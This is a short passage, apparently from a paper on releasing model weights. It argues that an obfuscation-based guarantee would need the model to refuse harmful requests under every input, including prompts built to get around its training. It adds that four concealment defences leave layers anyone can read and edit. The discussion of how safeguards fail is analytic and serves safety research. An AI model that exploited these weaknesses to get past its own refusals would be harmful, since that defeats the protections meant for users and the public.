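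The argument requires that M′ could exist, even if nobody knows how to build it. A developer who could build it would do better to release it instead. The argument also requires M to refuse harmful requests under every possible input, including prompts designed to get around its training. Otherwise, M′ would need the same harmful knowledge to match it. Current models fall well short of this. Obfuscation would also make a model hard to adapt, and adaptation is one of the main reasons for releasing weights. The four concealment defences leave an ordinary transformer whose layers anyone can read and edit separately, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.
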